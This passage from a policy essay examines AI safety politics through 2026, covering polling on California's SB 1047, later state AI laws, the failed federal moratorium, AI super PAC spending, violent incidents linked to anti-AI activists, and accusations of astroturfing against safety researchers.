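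The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk. The study is still fair evidence that an hour with a skilled speaker can persuade interested newcomers. But it measured only beliefs, so it doesn't contradict the British trial, which tested what people would do after reading about each harm.

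### The September sign-ups

The rush to join PauseAI UK looks like a better counterexample, since the group campaigns on the message that had just come last. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that the danger was no longer abstract, because AI agents had broken into real companies and a named person had given up a job over it. On that view, the public responded to a vivid event, as it did to the stories about chatbots and suicide.

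A simpler explanation is also possible: experiments measure how the average person responds, while movements recruit unusual people. If 50,000 of Britain's roughly 55 million adults signed up, they would be fewer than one in a thousand, and a trial with 3,467 participants would include about three of them. Extinction could therefore be the worst message for the average Briton and still be the best one for finding committed volunteers.

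## Have AI safety bills done better with the public behind them?

In September 2024, more than 4,000 people called the office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to ask him to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill. That figure comes from the sponsors' press release, reproduced in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener was the bill's author, but specialists had a large part in it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, helped to write it, according to The American Prospect, and the centre's lobbying arm was one of its sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which was more than the estimated cost of any model then known. Developers would have had to test those models, write safety plans, report incidents, hire outside auditors every year and keep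 the ability to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. The bill contained five of the researchers' six usual proposals, leaving out only international limits on training.

Both experts and lay people supported the bill. The sponsors' list of supporters includes more than 70 academics, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and over 120 employees of leading AI companies. It also includes more than 100 youth leaders, 180 artists (mostly from Hollywood), and several unions, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

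Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist whose birthday party Newsom had attended. Eight Californian Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi publicly opposed it the next day. Some researchers also opposed it, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who argued that it would hurt universities and developers who publish their models openly. Because distinguished experts disagreed about the bill, Newsom could sign or veto it without seeming to ignore science.

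State legislators were mostly in favour, and the Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. But legislators later weakened the bill. The original text would have let California's attorney general sue a developer for careless safety practices before anyone was hurt. After a request from Anthropic, legislators limited such suits to cases where critical harm had happened or was imminent. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, this greatly reduced the bill's protective power. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this.

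Earlier that month the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation, had polled Californians on Anthropic's proposals. AIPI's *Poll* reported that 65% supported the bill as it stood and most did not want it to be less aggressive, but legislators made the change anyway.

Newsom's stated objection was technical. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it singled out the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He did not mention the polls or the callers.

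Newsom's criticism of the size threshold is fair, since computing power is only a rough guide to danger. But exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. So the threshold can't have been his whole objection to SB 1047, and he probably cared more about how much the bill would have required of companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* blames industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, also blamed the industry. Both groups had just lost, and neither could know what persuaded him.

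### How the question changed the answer

Between May and September 2024, pollsters found support for SB 1047 ranging from 28% to 77%. The highest figure came from a survey that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned in May. The table gives three other surveys whose wording is public.

| Poll of California voters, 2024 | What the question told people | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
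| AIPI, July | Companies would have to run safety tests and would be liable for catastrophes if they took too few precautions. Supporters fear cyberattacks and biological weapons; opponents fear harm to small and open-source developers. | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | A new state agency would decide how companies develop AI. Small startups might pay tens of millions in fines, and jobs might leave California. | 28% | 46% |
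| AIPI with Dean Ball, 13–14 September | Developers would have to adopt safety protocols, audits and certification. Opponents fear concentrated power and harm to open-source AI; supporters fear cyberattacks and biological weapons. | 62% | 25% |

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the August poll. The full questionnaire, in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), shows that respondents had just read that AI could bring up to 11 million new jobs to the state. The questionnaire's description of the bill was also misleading, because a small startup could not have afforded to train a model the bill covered.

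The September poll is the most trustworthy, because Ball, a policy researcher who was sceptical of the bill, helped word it. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports majority support among Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%). The supporters' argument came last in the question, which may have raised support slightly.

The same poll tested the effect of telling people who was on each side. After reading more arguments, 54% agreed with the bill's supporters. When the question named Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and a large union among the supporters, and Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco among the critics, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is no sign that naming two of the most famous AI researchers raised support above the level found with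 the plain description.

A poll like this measures what people think of a paragraph they have just read. AIPI concedes that AI matters less to voters than other issues. Newsom was also term-limited, so Californians could not have voted him out as governor even if they had remembered the veto.

### The ban on state AI laws

In 2025 the industry tried to stop states from passing such laws at all. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. Republicans put a ten-year version into President Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the House in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was a top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, and White House advisers backed it.

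State officials had the most obvious reason to resist, because they would have lost powers. Seventeen Republican governors and about 40 attorneys general objected. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Transformer's Nicky Woolf (*How MAGA learned to love AI safety*) that her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from AI and would not meet again for two years.

Senator Ted Cruz, who was in charge of the provision, made it less popular by tying it to federal broadband money. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that campaigners warned states they could lose their share of a $42 billion fund, far more than the $500 million the provision set aside for AI.

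On 29 June, Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, until then the ban's loudest Republican critic. The deal shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and faces. That night the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work as Blackburn intended. Advocacy groups, including several concerned with AI safety, took the analysis to Senate leaders the next day.

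Meanwhile, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, persuaded the broadcaster Steve Bannon to spend an hour of his programme on the subject. In Tina Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Davis claims that 3,000 people then contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon rang Blackburn to promise his audience's support, and Davis urged the White House to stay out of the fight. Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening. Her office denies that Bannon changed her mind, but Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that events went roughly as Bannon and Davis described.

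The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, but the outcome was closer than that suggests. That evening the chamber had been split 50–50, with Blackburn and two other Republicans siding with the Democrats, until Susan Collins joined them. Trump made no statement, and at about four in the morning the remaining Republicans gave up, including Cruz, who voted to strike his own proposal.

In *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Andrews reports that Blackburn explained her vote on the Senate floor by listing bills on online privacy and people's likenesses that Congress had failed to pass, and said that the states had acted instead. She did not mention extreme risks. The closest anyone came to raising them was the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, who wrote that nobody knows what AI will be capable of in ten years. The Associated Press's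 *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) attributes the result mainly to conservatives' distrust of big technology companies.

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives AI safety groups a lot of credit but calls the vote a victory for opponents of big tech. It guesses that the Senate would have approved a ban limited to laws like SB 1047. This is plausible because Blackburn was content with a compromise that would have blocked such laws as long as children and musicians were protected. Leicht says PauseAI's part in the campaign was tiny compared with Bannon's, and thinks this helped because nobody could dismiss the opposition as the work of AI safety funders.

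The public pressure came mostly from people worried about something other than AI safety, but it kept state AI safety laws possible. LawAI's analysis was useful because Blackburn already feared for Tennessee's protections and Bannon's audience was pressing senators to drop the ban on state AI laws. A memo on how the ban would affect model evaluations probably wouldn't have persuaded anyone.

### What the narrower laws kept

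After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend rules for advanced AI. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations.

Legislators weakened the bill further before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes they made to satisfy opponents. They removed outside audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and kept companies' assessments of risks from internal use out of public view. In return, the bill gained supporters. Its sponsors included Encode, a youth-led group that had brought together more than 20 technology and youth safety organisations. KQED's *Newsom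 Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Anthropic endorsed the bill and Meta welcomed it as a positive step.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul could have vetoed it, but in December she proposed what City & State (2025) describes as a complete rewrite. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her complaint that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Lobbyists wanted New York to copy California. The sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, accepted most of California's approach but won back stricter incident reporting, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Hochul signed the act on 19 December, eight days after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge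 state AI laws.

| Bill | Outside audits | Deadline for reporting incidents | Leading AI companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Every year | 72 hours | OpenAI and Google against; Anthropic mildly in favour | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Removed | 15 days | Anthropic in favour; Meta approved | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Removed | 72 hours | Industry lobbied to weaken it | Signed, December 2025 |
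| SB 315, Illinois | Every year from 2028 | 72 hours | OpenAI and Anthropic not among the opponents | Signed, July 2026 |

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that technology companies lobbied fiercely in Illinois, but that Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part. The polls can't explain the difference between the states, because Californians favoured a bill with audits in 2024 and did not get them. The two companies' attitude is a better explanation. Illinois also acted last, when it could build on the other two laws and AI had become a bigger political subject. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes.

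The Illinois audits are narrower than many voters would assume. The auditor checks whether a company followed its own published safety framework, so a company with an unambitious framework could pass easily. SB 1047 would also have let the state act against a dangerous release. The governors signed the researchers' less demanding proposals, on publishing frameworks and reporting incidents. They removed or never received the parts that could have stopped a company from doing something.

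### Washington in 2026

On 12 June, in the federal government's most forceful step of the year, the Commerce Department used existing export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this, together with a supposedly voluntary scheme for early government access to new models, as licensing in practice. Such licensing is stricter than anything in the state laws, and no visible public campaign led to it.

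Public alarm peaked in September. News emerged that AI agents had broken into companies, then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and then people rushed to join PauseAI UK and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. On 29 September Trump and the AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

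Three weeks is too short to tell which of these events mattered most. Their order suggests that incidents and insiders set off the public alarm, which then made inaction awkward for politicians. Company interest also helps explain the form of the accord, because the heads of several companies had already endorsed slowing down, and voluntary promises burden them less than a law would.

The accord did produce a promise of audits. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). That is at least a year before Illinois requires any audit. But the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled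 what they should check. Illinois can also enforce its law, while a company that breaks this promise risks only embarrassment.

Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also have let evaluators work without a licence and overridden some state laws. Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

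Amodei's November plan, which would give the government more power to block risky training, came a few weeks after the backlash. The timing may be a coincidence, because a leaked draft and a chief executive's essay serve different purposes. Neither proposal had become law by early December, so the federal government still had no general AI safety statute.

### Did AI decide any votes?

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, both sides of the argument over regulation used super PACs to try to show politicians that AI could win or lose them a seat. Super PACs are American campaign committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light rules and a national standard that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's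 president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has support from Anthropic and Amodei, though Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the use of its donations in elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 races for Congress, according to a tracker cited in Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). More than a quarter went to one Democratic primary in New York City, where the candidates included Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million.

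Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The side that spent more lost, and voters had no strong opponent of regulation to choose instead. The result is therefore weak evidence that writing an AI law hurts a legislator, and we can learn very little from it about what voters think of audits.

After that, the industry put little money into close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. The most Leading the Future spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won.

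Most Republicans funded by either network lost, but voters usually punish the president's party in midterms, so they may not have been thinking about AI. The clearest evidence that AI can move votes comes from local ballot measures, where voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 cases on the same night. Politicians can reasonably conclude that promising to stop a data centre is popular. They have no comparable evidence about incident reporting, and no candidate seems to have won or lost a seat over it.

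The money may also have changed legislators' behaviour without changing any result, since a politician who expects an $8 million campaign against her may never introduce a bill. After the Bores race, she would know that the industry was willing to spend that much, and that another network might spend more to support her.

### Measures that had no constituency

Politicians have acted on AI safety without voters forcing them to, contrary to what advocates of a broad movement argue. President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, and Britain founded its AI Safety Institute the following month. Both measures owed far more to advisers and researchers than to voters.

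A more defensible claim is that such measures don't last, but the evidence for this is mixed. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The British institute survived a change of government in 2024, became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and was still testing the newest models in December 2026. Its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name but kept operating. The European Union has delayed parts of its AI Act, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

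The AI safety institutes probably lasted because governments found them useful and companies had little reason to fight them. The British institute depends on companies' cooperation and cannot block a model's release. If insiders secure a measure that burdens the industry more, without a public campaign, it may need voters to defend it.

The state laws have had such defenders so far. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. A federal law could still override them. The coalition that protected state powers in 2025 might not do so again, because Blackburn and many of her allies were defending laws on children and artists. The next bill could properly exempt those laws and override the ones on catastrophic risk.

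## Have protests, threats and charges of astroturfing discredited AI safety researchers?

If Congress overrides the state laws on catastrophic risk, supporters of those laws will need voters who care enough to object. Anton Leicht thinks AI safety groups would harm themselves by organising such voters. Within eight months of his September 2025 essay, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat and somebody threw a petrol bomb at its chief executive's home, so part of his prediction can now be checked.

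### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht argues that a shared commitment to a vague idea and a specific demand holds a movement together, and that its members judge progress by whether they are getting the demand. Changing the demand later feels like betrayal and often splits the group. Technical proposals for AI, however, have to change as the facts behind them change. A cap on the computing power used for training, for example, loses its effect if developers learn to get most of their gains by refining a finished model or by giving it more computing power when it answers.

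Progress is also hard to see because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and still show that they are pursuing the same goal. Some apparent victories may even be defeats, as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally.

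Leicht thinks these two weaknesses make the movement easy to capture. Transparency rules and whistleblower protections are too modest to bring out a crowd, so organisers will have to appeal to worries about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. Those causes have simpler demands, and politicians will compete to take them up before the 2028 presidential election. Someone with an easier message will tell members what to ask for next if the movement's leaders can't.

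Leicht's remaining two steps concern reputation. Radicals can damage the credibility of experts, especially when the same donors fund both. His precedent is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a large donor to AI safety, whose downfall hurt the field although he had never protested on its behalf. Organised campaigning could also make real public concern look manufactured. Leicht imagines that AI safety donors had spent the months before the 2025 moratorium vote building groups on the populist right. Supporters of the moratorium could then have traced the calls to senators back to those donors and dismissed all the calls.

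He would prefer a mix of narrow groups, each speaking for a particular set of people. His model is Encode, the youth group that sponsored SB 53 and has also worked on laws against sexual images of children. Similar groups could represent artists on copyright or workers on jobs. He expects them to resist capture because their causes are narrow, and to do less damage to researchers because few people would associate the groups with AI safety.

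### The replies

John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, replied beneath the essay that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who discusses a danger to his children. He added that people believe their neighbours far more than experts. Leicht answered that he welcomes anybody who wants to take part and objects only to strategists deliberately building a movement. He argued that nobody needs to build one if the public is as ready as Sherman thinks.

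The history of other movements counts against that answer, because popular opinion rarely reaches lawmakers unless someone pays to organise it. Most Americans favoured a nuclear freeze, but it reached ballots and town meetings because organisers put it there. Health reformers in 2010 had a network because unions and community groups had built one.

PauseAI US makes a similar point about AI. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that a pause is already popular and that the group's job is to turn that support into action. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will pass something on AI anyway, and that the constituencies that turn up will shape it. The moratorium fight supports his view, since the exemptions Senator Blackburn negotiated covered children and performers, who had organised defenders.

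Transformer argues for a broader base on the grounds that insiders have lost credibility by being insiders. In a survey of 17 AI safety specialists about two years earlier, their main complaints about the field were that its arguments were too theoretical and its people too insular. One of them, Daniel Filan of the research group METR, said that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect something had gone wrong.

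A reader of Leicht's essay questioned his claim that movements can't change their demands. Leicht had cited the campaign for Brexit, whose supporters did not move to another cause after Britain voted to leave the European Union. The reader replied that within a decade much of the same coalition had reassembled under the same leader to complain that elites had thwarted Brexit. The reader thought that movements change their demands easily, usually by asking for more, and that this strengthened Leicht's conclusion because growing demands seldom make good policy.

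So far, outdated demands have been at least as much a problem for experts as for campaigners. PauseAI still asks for a halt until developers can show that their systems are safe, a demand that can't go out of date because it includes no number. The California and Illinois laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, which may go out of date.

### The lockdown at OpenAI

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, *Wired* reported an internal alert that an activist linked to Stop AI had expressed interest in hurting employees and might have tried to obtain weapons. Security staff told people to take off their badges before leaving the building, though they saw no sign of an active threat.

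The next day Stop AI identified the man as Sam Kirchner, one of its founders. Morgan (2026), writing for the online magazine UnHerd, reports that a new leader, Matthew Hall, had been moving the group's message away from extinction alone, because he thought that people who are too frightened shut down. Kirchner was apparently frustrated by the change and stormed out of a planning meeting. He came back to ask for access to the group's money, and when Hall refused, Kirchner hit him several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

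Kirchner later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him. He then missed a court date over an earlier blockade of OpenAI's doors, and members found his home empty. The group warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, but said it knew of no specific threat. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that he was still missing, so no court has examined the allegation.

PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and said it had no connection with him or his organisation. Stop AI held its last public event of the year at San Francisco City Hall, where members prayed for the lives of AI company employees. The group now talks more about surveillance, autonomous weapons and jobs. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its leaders, told Morgan that for her the campaign is about being anti-establishment and anti-fascist.

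Leicht could fairly call that capture. But the broadening also moved the group away from apocalyptic language, and the man who allegedly gave up on nonviolence had wanted to keep the original message. Here, two of the dangers Leicht lists, capture and radicalism, worked against each other.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police at the headquarters arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

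A Texas man charged in connection with an attack on an AI company was carrying kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the document listed the names and supposed addresses of AI executives and investors and called for killing them. It also discussed "our impending extinction".

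California prosecutors charged him with offences including attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, with possible sentences ranging from 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to the Associated Press article *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

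In June police were looking for a young woman who might have helped the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's CEO. She had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. The man's lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). His diagnosis could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not asking for that. Prosecutors have complained in court that the defence blacked out most of a doctor's report, according to Courthouse News.

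Moreno-Gama had little connection to organised campaigning. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group, but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous". PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. Within two days police also arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house, but released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

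Officials condemned the violence without blaming researchers. US Attorney Craig Missakian said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked people to tone down both their rhetoric and their tactics.

Some journalists and commentators connected the incidents with the wider cause. Fortune (2026) called Moreno-Gama a "20 year old AI doomer", and Techdirt had already used Kirchner's case to warn about "doomer rhetoric". Many people on social media took Moreno-Gama's side. Transformer found posts, often under real names, that included jokes about his skill at pouring cocktails and an offer to pay into a bail fund. AI safety insiders were much quicker to condemn him.

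Transformer's explanation is that researchers raised the alarm before building a movement that alarmed people could join. It notes that decades of climate activism have not led to many attacks on oil executives. But climate campaigners have seldom told people that everyone may die within two or three years. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked others to stop saying such things. One suspect with a psychiatric diagnosis is too little evidence to tell whether the message or the lack of a movement to join matters more.

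### Looking for the damage

The surveys of trust in AI scientists date from February and October 2025, before both incidents, so they can't show whether trust changed afterward. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, but that poll measured opinions of the technology, not of the people who warn against it.

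Legislators showed no sign of backing away. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act four weeks after the lockdown. She had weakened it, but her stated complaint was not about protesters. Illinois adopted the strongest of the state laws three months after the attack on Altman's house. That same month Michaël Trazzi announced three researchers for his march, so the attack had not frightened all researchers away from campaigners. In September tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI UK, whose sister organisation had spent April explaining Moreno-Gama's messages.

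The incidents may still have done harm. A senator who quietly decided not to sponsor a bill would leave no record, and the later alarm over AI agents may have hidden an earlier loss of sympathy. But any large loss of standing should have shown up by December 2026.

The campaign groups did suffer. Fortune wrote that Stop AI had lost momentum after Kirchner's disappearance, and PauseAI had to answer for a man whose only involvement was posting in its forum. This resembles the results of the radical flank experiments, in which extreme tactics mostly harmed the people who used them. Both groups immediately and publicly disowned the two men, which was probably the most useful thing they could do for researchers and themselves.

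### Charges against people who never marched

Critics accused AI safety researchers of serving donors while AI protests were still tiny. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI policy advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. PauseAI UK's first protest, held that same year, had two participants.

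In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was planning to fund AI safety research. They complained that findings in the field were often self-referential and that researchers had not improved them in response to outside critics. The leaders were officially attacking the researchers' competence, but they objected to their methods rather than their allies.

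In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general to look into whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute whose staff write papers and advise governments, should have registered as a foreign agent.

A second accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering" and blamed the company for the spread of state regulation. Axios reports that he also called Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan regulatory capture.

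SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture because most of its duties fall on the largest developers, not on the start-ups that Sacks wanted to protect. A rule requiring government permission before training would be a better example, since large companies can more easily afford the lawyers.

Even the kind of group that Leicht recommends has faced suspicion about its donors. Encode had filed a brief opposing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, in a case brought by Elon Musk. In October 2025 Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI, which wanted to know whether Musk was behind the company's critics. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode. A narrow, respectable group may avoid being discredited by association with protesters, but its opponents can still question its funding.

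The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called efforts to communicate AI risks "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer. The founders of his firm are among the largest donors to Leading the Future, which by April 2026 claimed to have raised $140 million. The table shows whom each critic attacked.

| Charge | Critic | Target | Had the target protested? |
|---|---|---|---|
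| Donors place advisers in government, 2023 | *Politico* | Open Philanthropy and the advisers it paid for | No |
| Research that only insiders check, 2023 | House science committee leaders | AI safety researchers | No |
| Foreign influence, 2024 | Cruz | Centre for the Governance of AI | No |
| Regulatory capture, 2025 and 2026 | Vance, Sacks | Large AI companies, especially Anthropic | No |
| Hidden backing from a rival, 2025 | OpenAI | Encode | No, it lobbied and filed a court brief |
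| Dangerous "doomer rhetoric", 2025 | Techdirt | Stop AI and people who share its fears | Some had |
| "Dark money" propaganda | Andreessen | People who publicise AI risks | Some had |
| Manufactured panic, 2026 | Welborn, on HotAir | A small street protest | Yes |

Officials have mostly directed their charges at researchers, foundations and companies. Staying away from marches did not protect these groups. Leicht, who warned that a movement would give critics more material, wrote that officials were already tracing AI safety money in 2025, before there was much of a movement. His warning may still be right, and Welborn's mockery is an example, but officials did not need that material to make their charges.

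These accusations are harder to answer than Reagan's claim that foreign agents helped create the freeze campaign, because the donations are real. A few foundations pay for a large share of AI safety research, and some also pay for campaigning. Researchers can reply that a grant doesn't make a finding false, but they can't deny the grants. Disclosing their funders and getting critics from outside the field to review their work would help more than avoiding protests, and would also address the House committee's complaint.

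It is less clear whether the charges changed any decision. Two months after Sacks attacked Anthropic, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but White House advisers had wanted to stop those laws since the spring. A year later, despite Sacks's charge, the White House got six companies, including Anthropic, to promise to hire outside auditors, as the researchers had proposed.

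Researchers can also damage their own credibility. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an astronomer who finds an asteroid heading for Earth and then keeps posting about zoning reform, which would make viewers start to doubt the asteroid. The essay recommends that AI safety organisations stay nonpartisan, that their most public staff keep other causes to themselves, and that everybody look for allies in both parties. This fits the experiments in which academics lost credibility by showing their party loyalties. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people worried about AI had been so wary of the left that they joined the AI companies and helped them race. That objection concerns what the researchers achieved and doesn't address whether Republicans believe them.

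### Words that researchers disowned

The case closest to the one Leicht feared involved his critic Sherman. The Center for AI Safety, the research organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, hired Sherman as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had appeared of a podcast in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' labs to "burn them down". The centre said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down. His words embarrassed the centre because it employed him, which is a closer tie than sharing a donor.

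Researchers have also had to correct other experts, not just the public. Specialists wrote the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Within days, *Reuters* reported that several of the AI researchers it cited objected to how the organisers had used their work. Some thought the letter put imagined catastrophes ahead of harms that AI was already causing. Max Tegmark, a physicist and then president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that citing researchers for one sentence did not mean they endorsed the whole letter.
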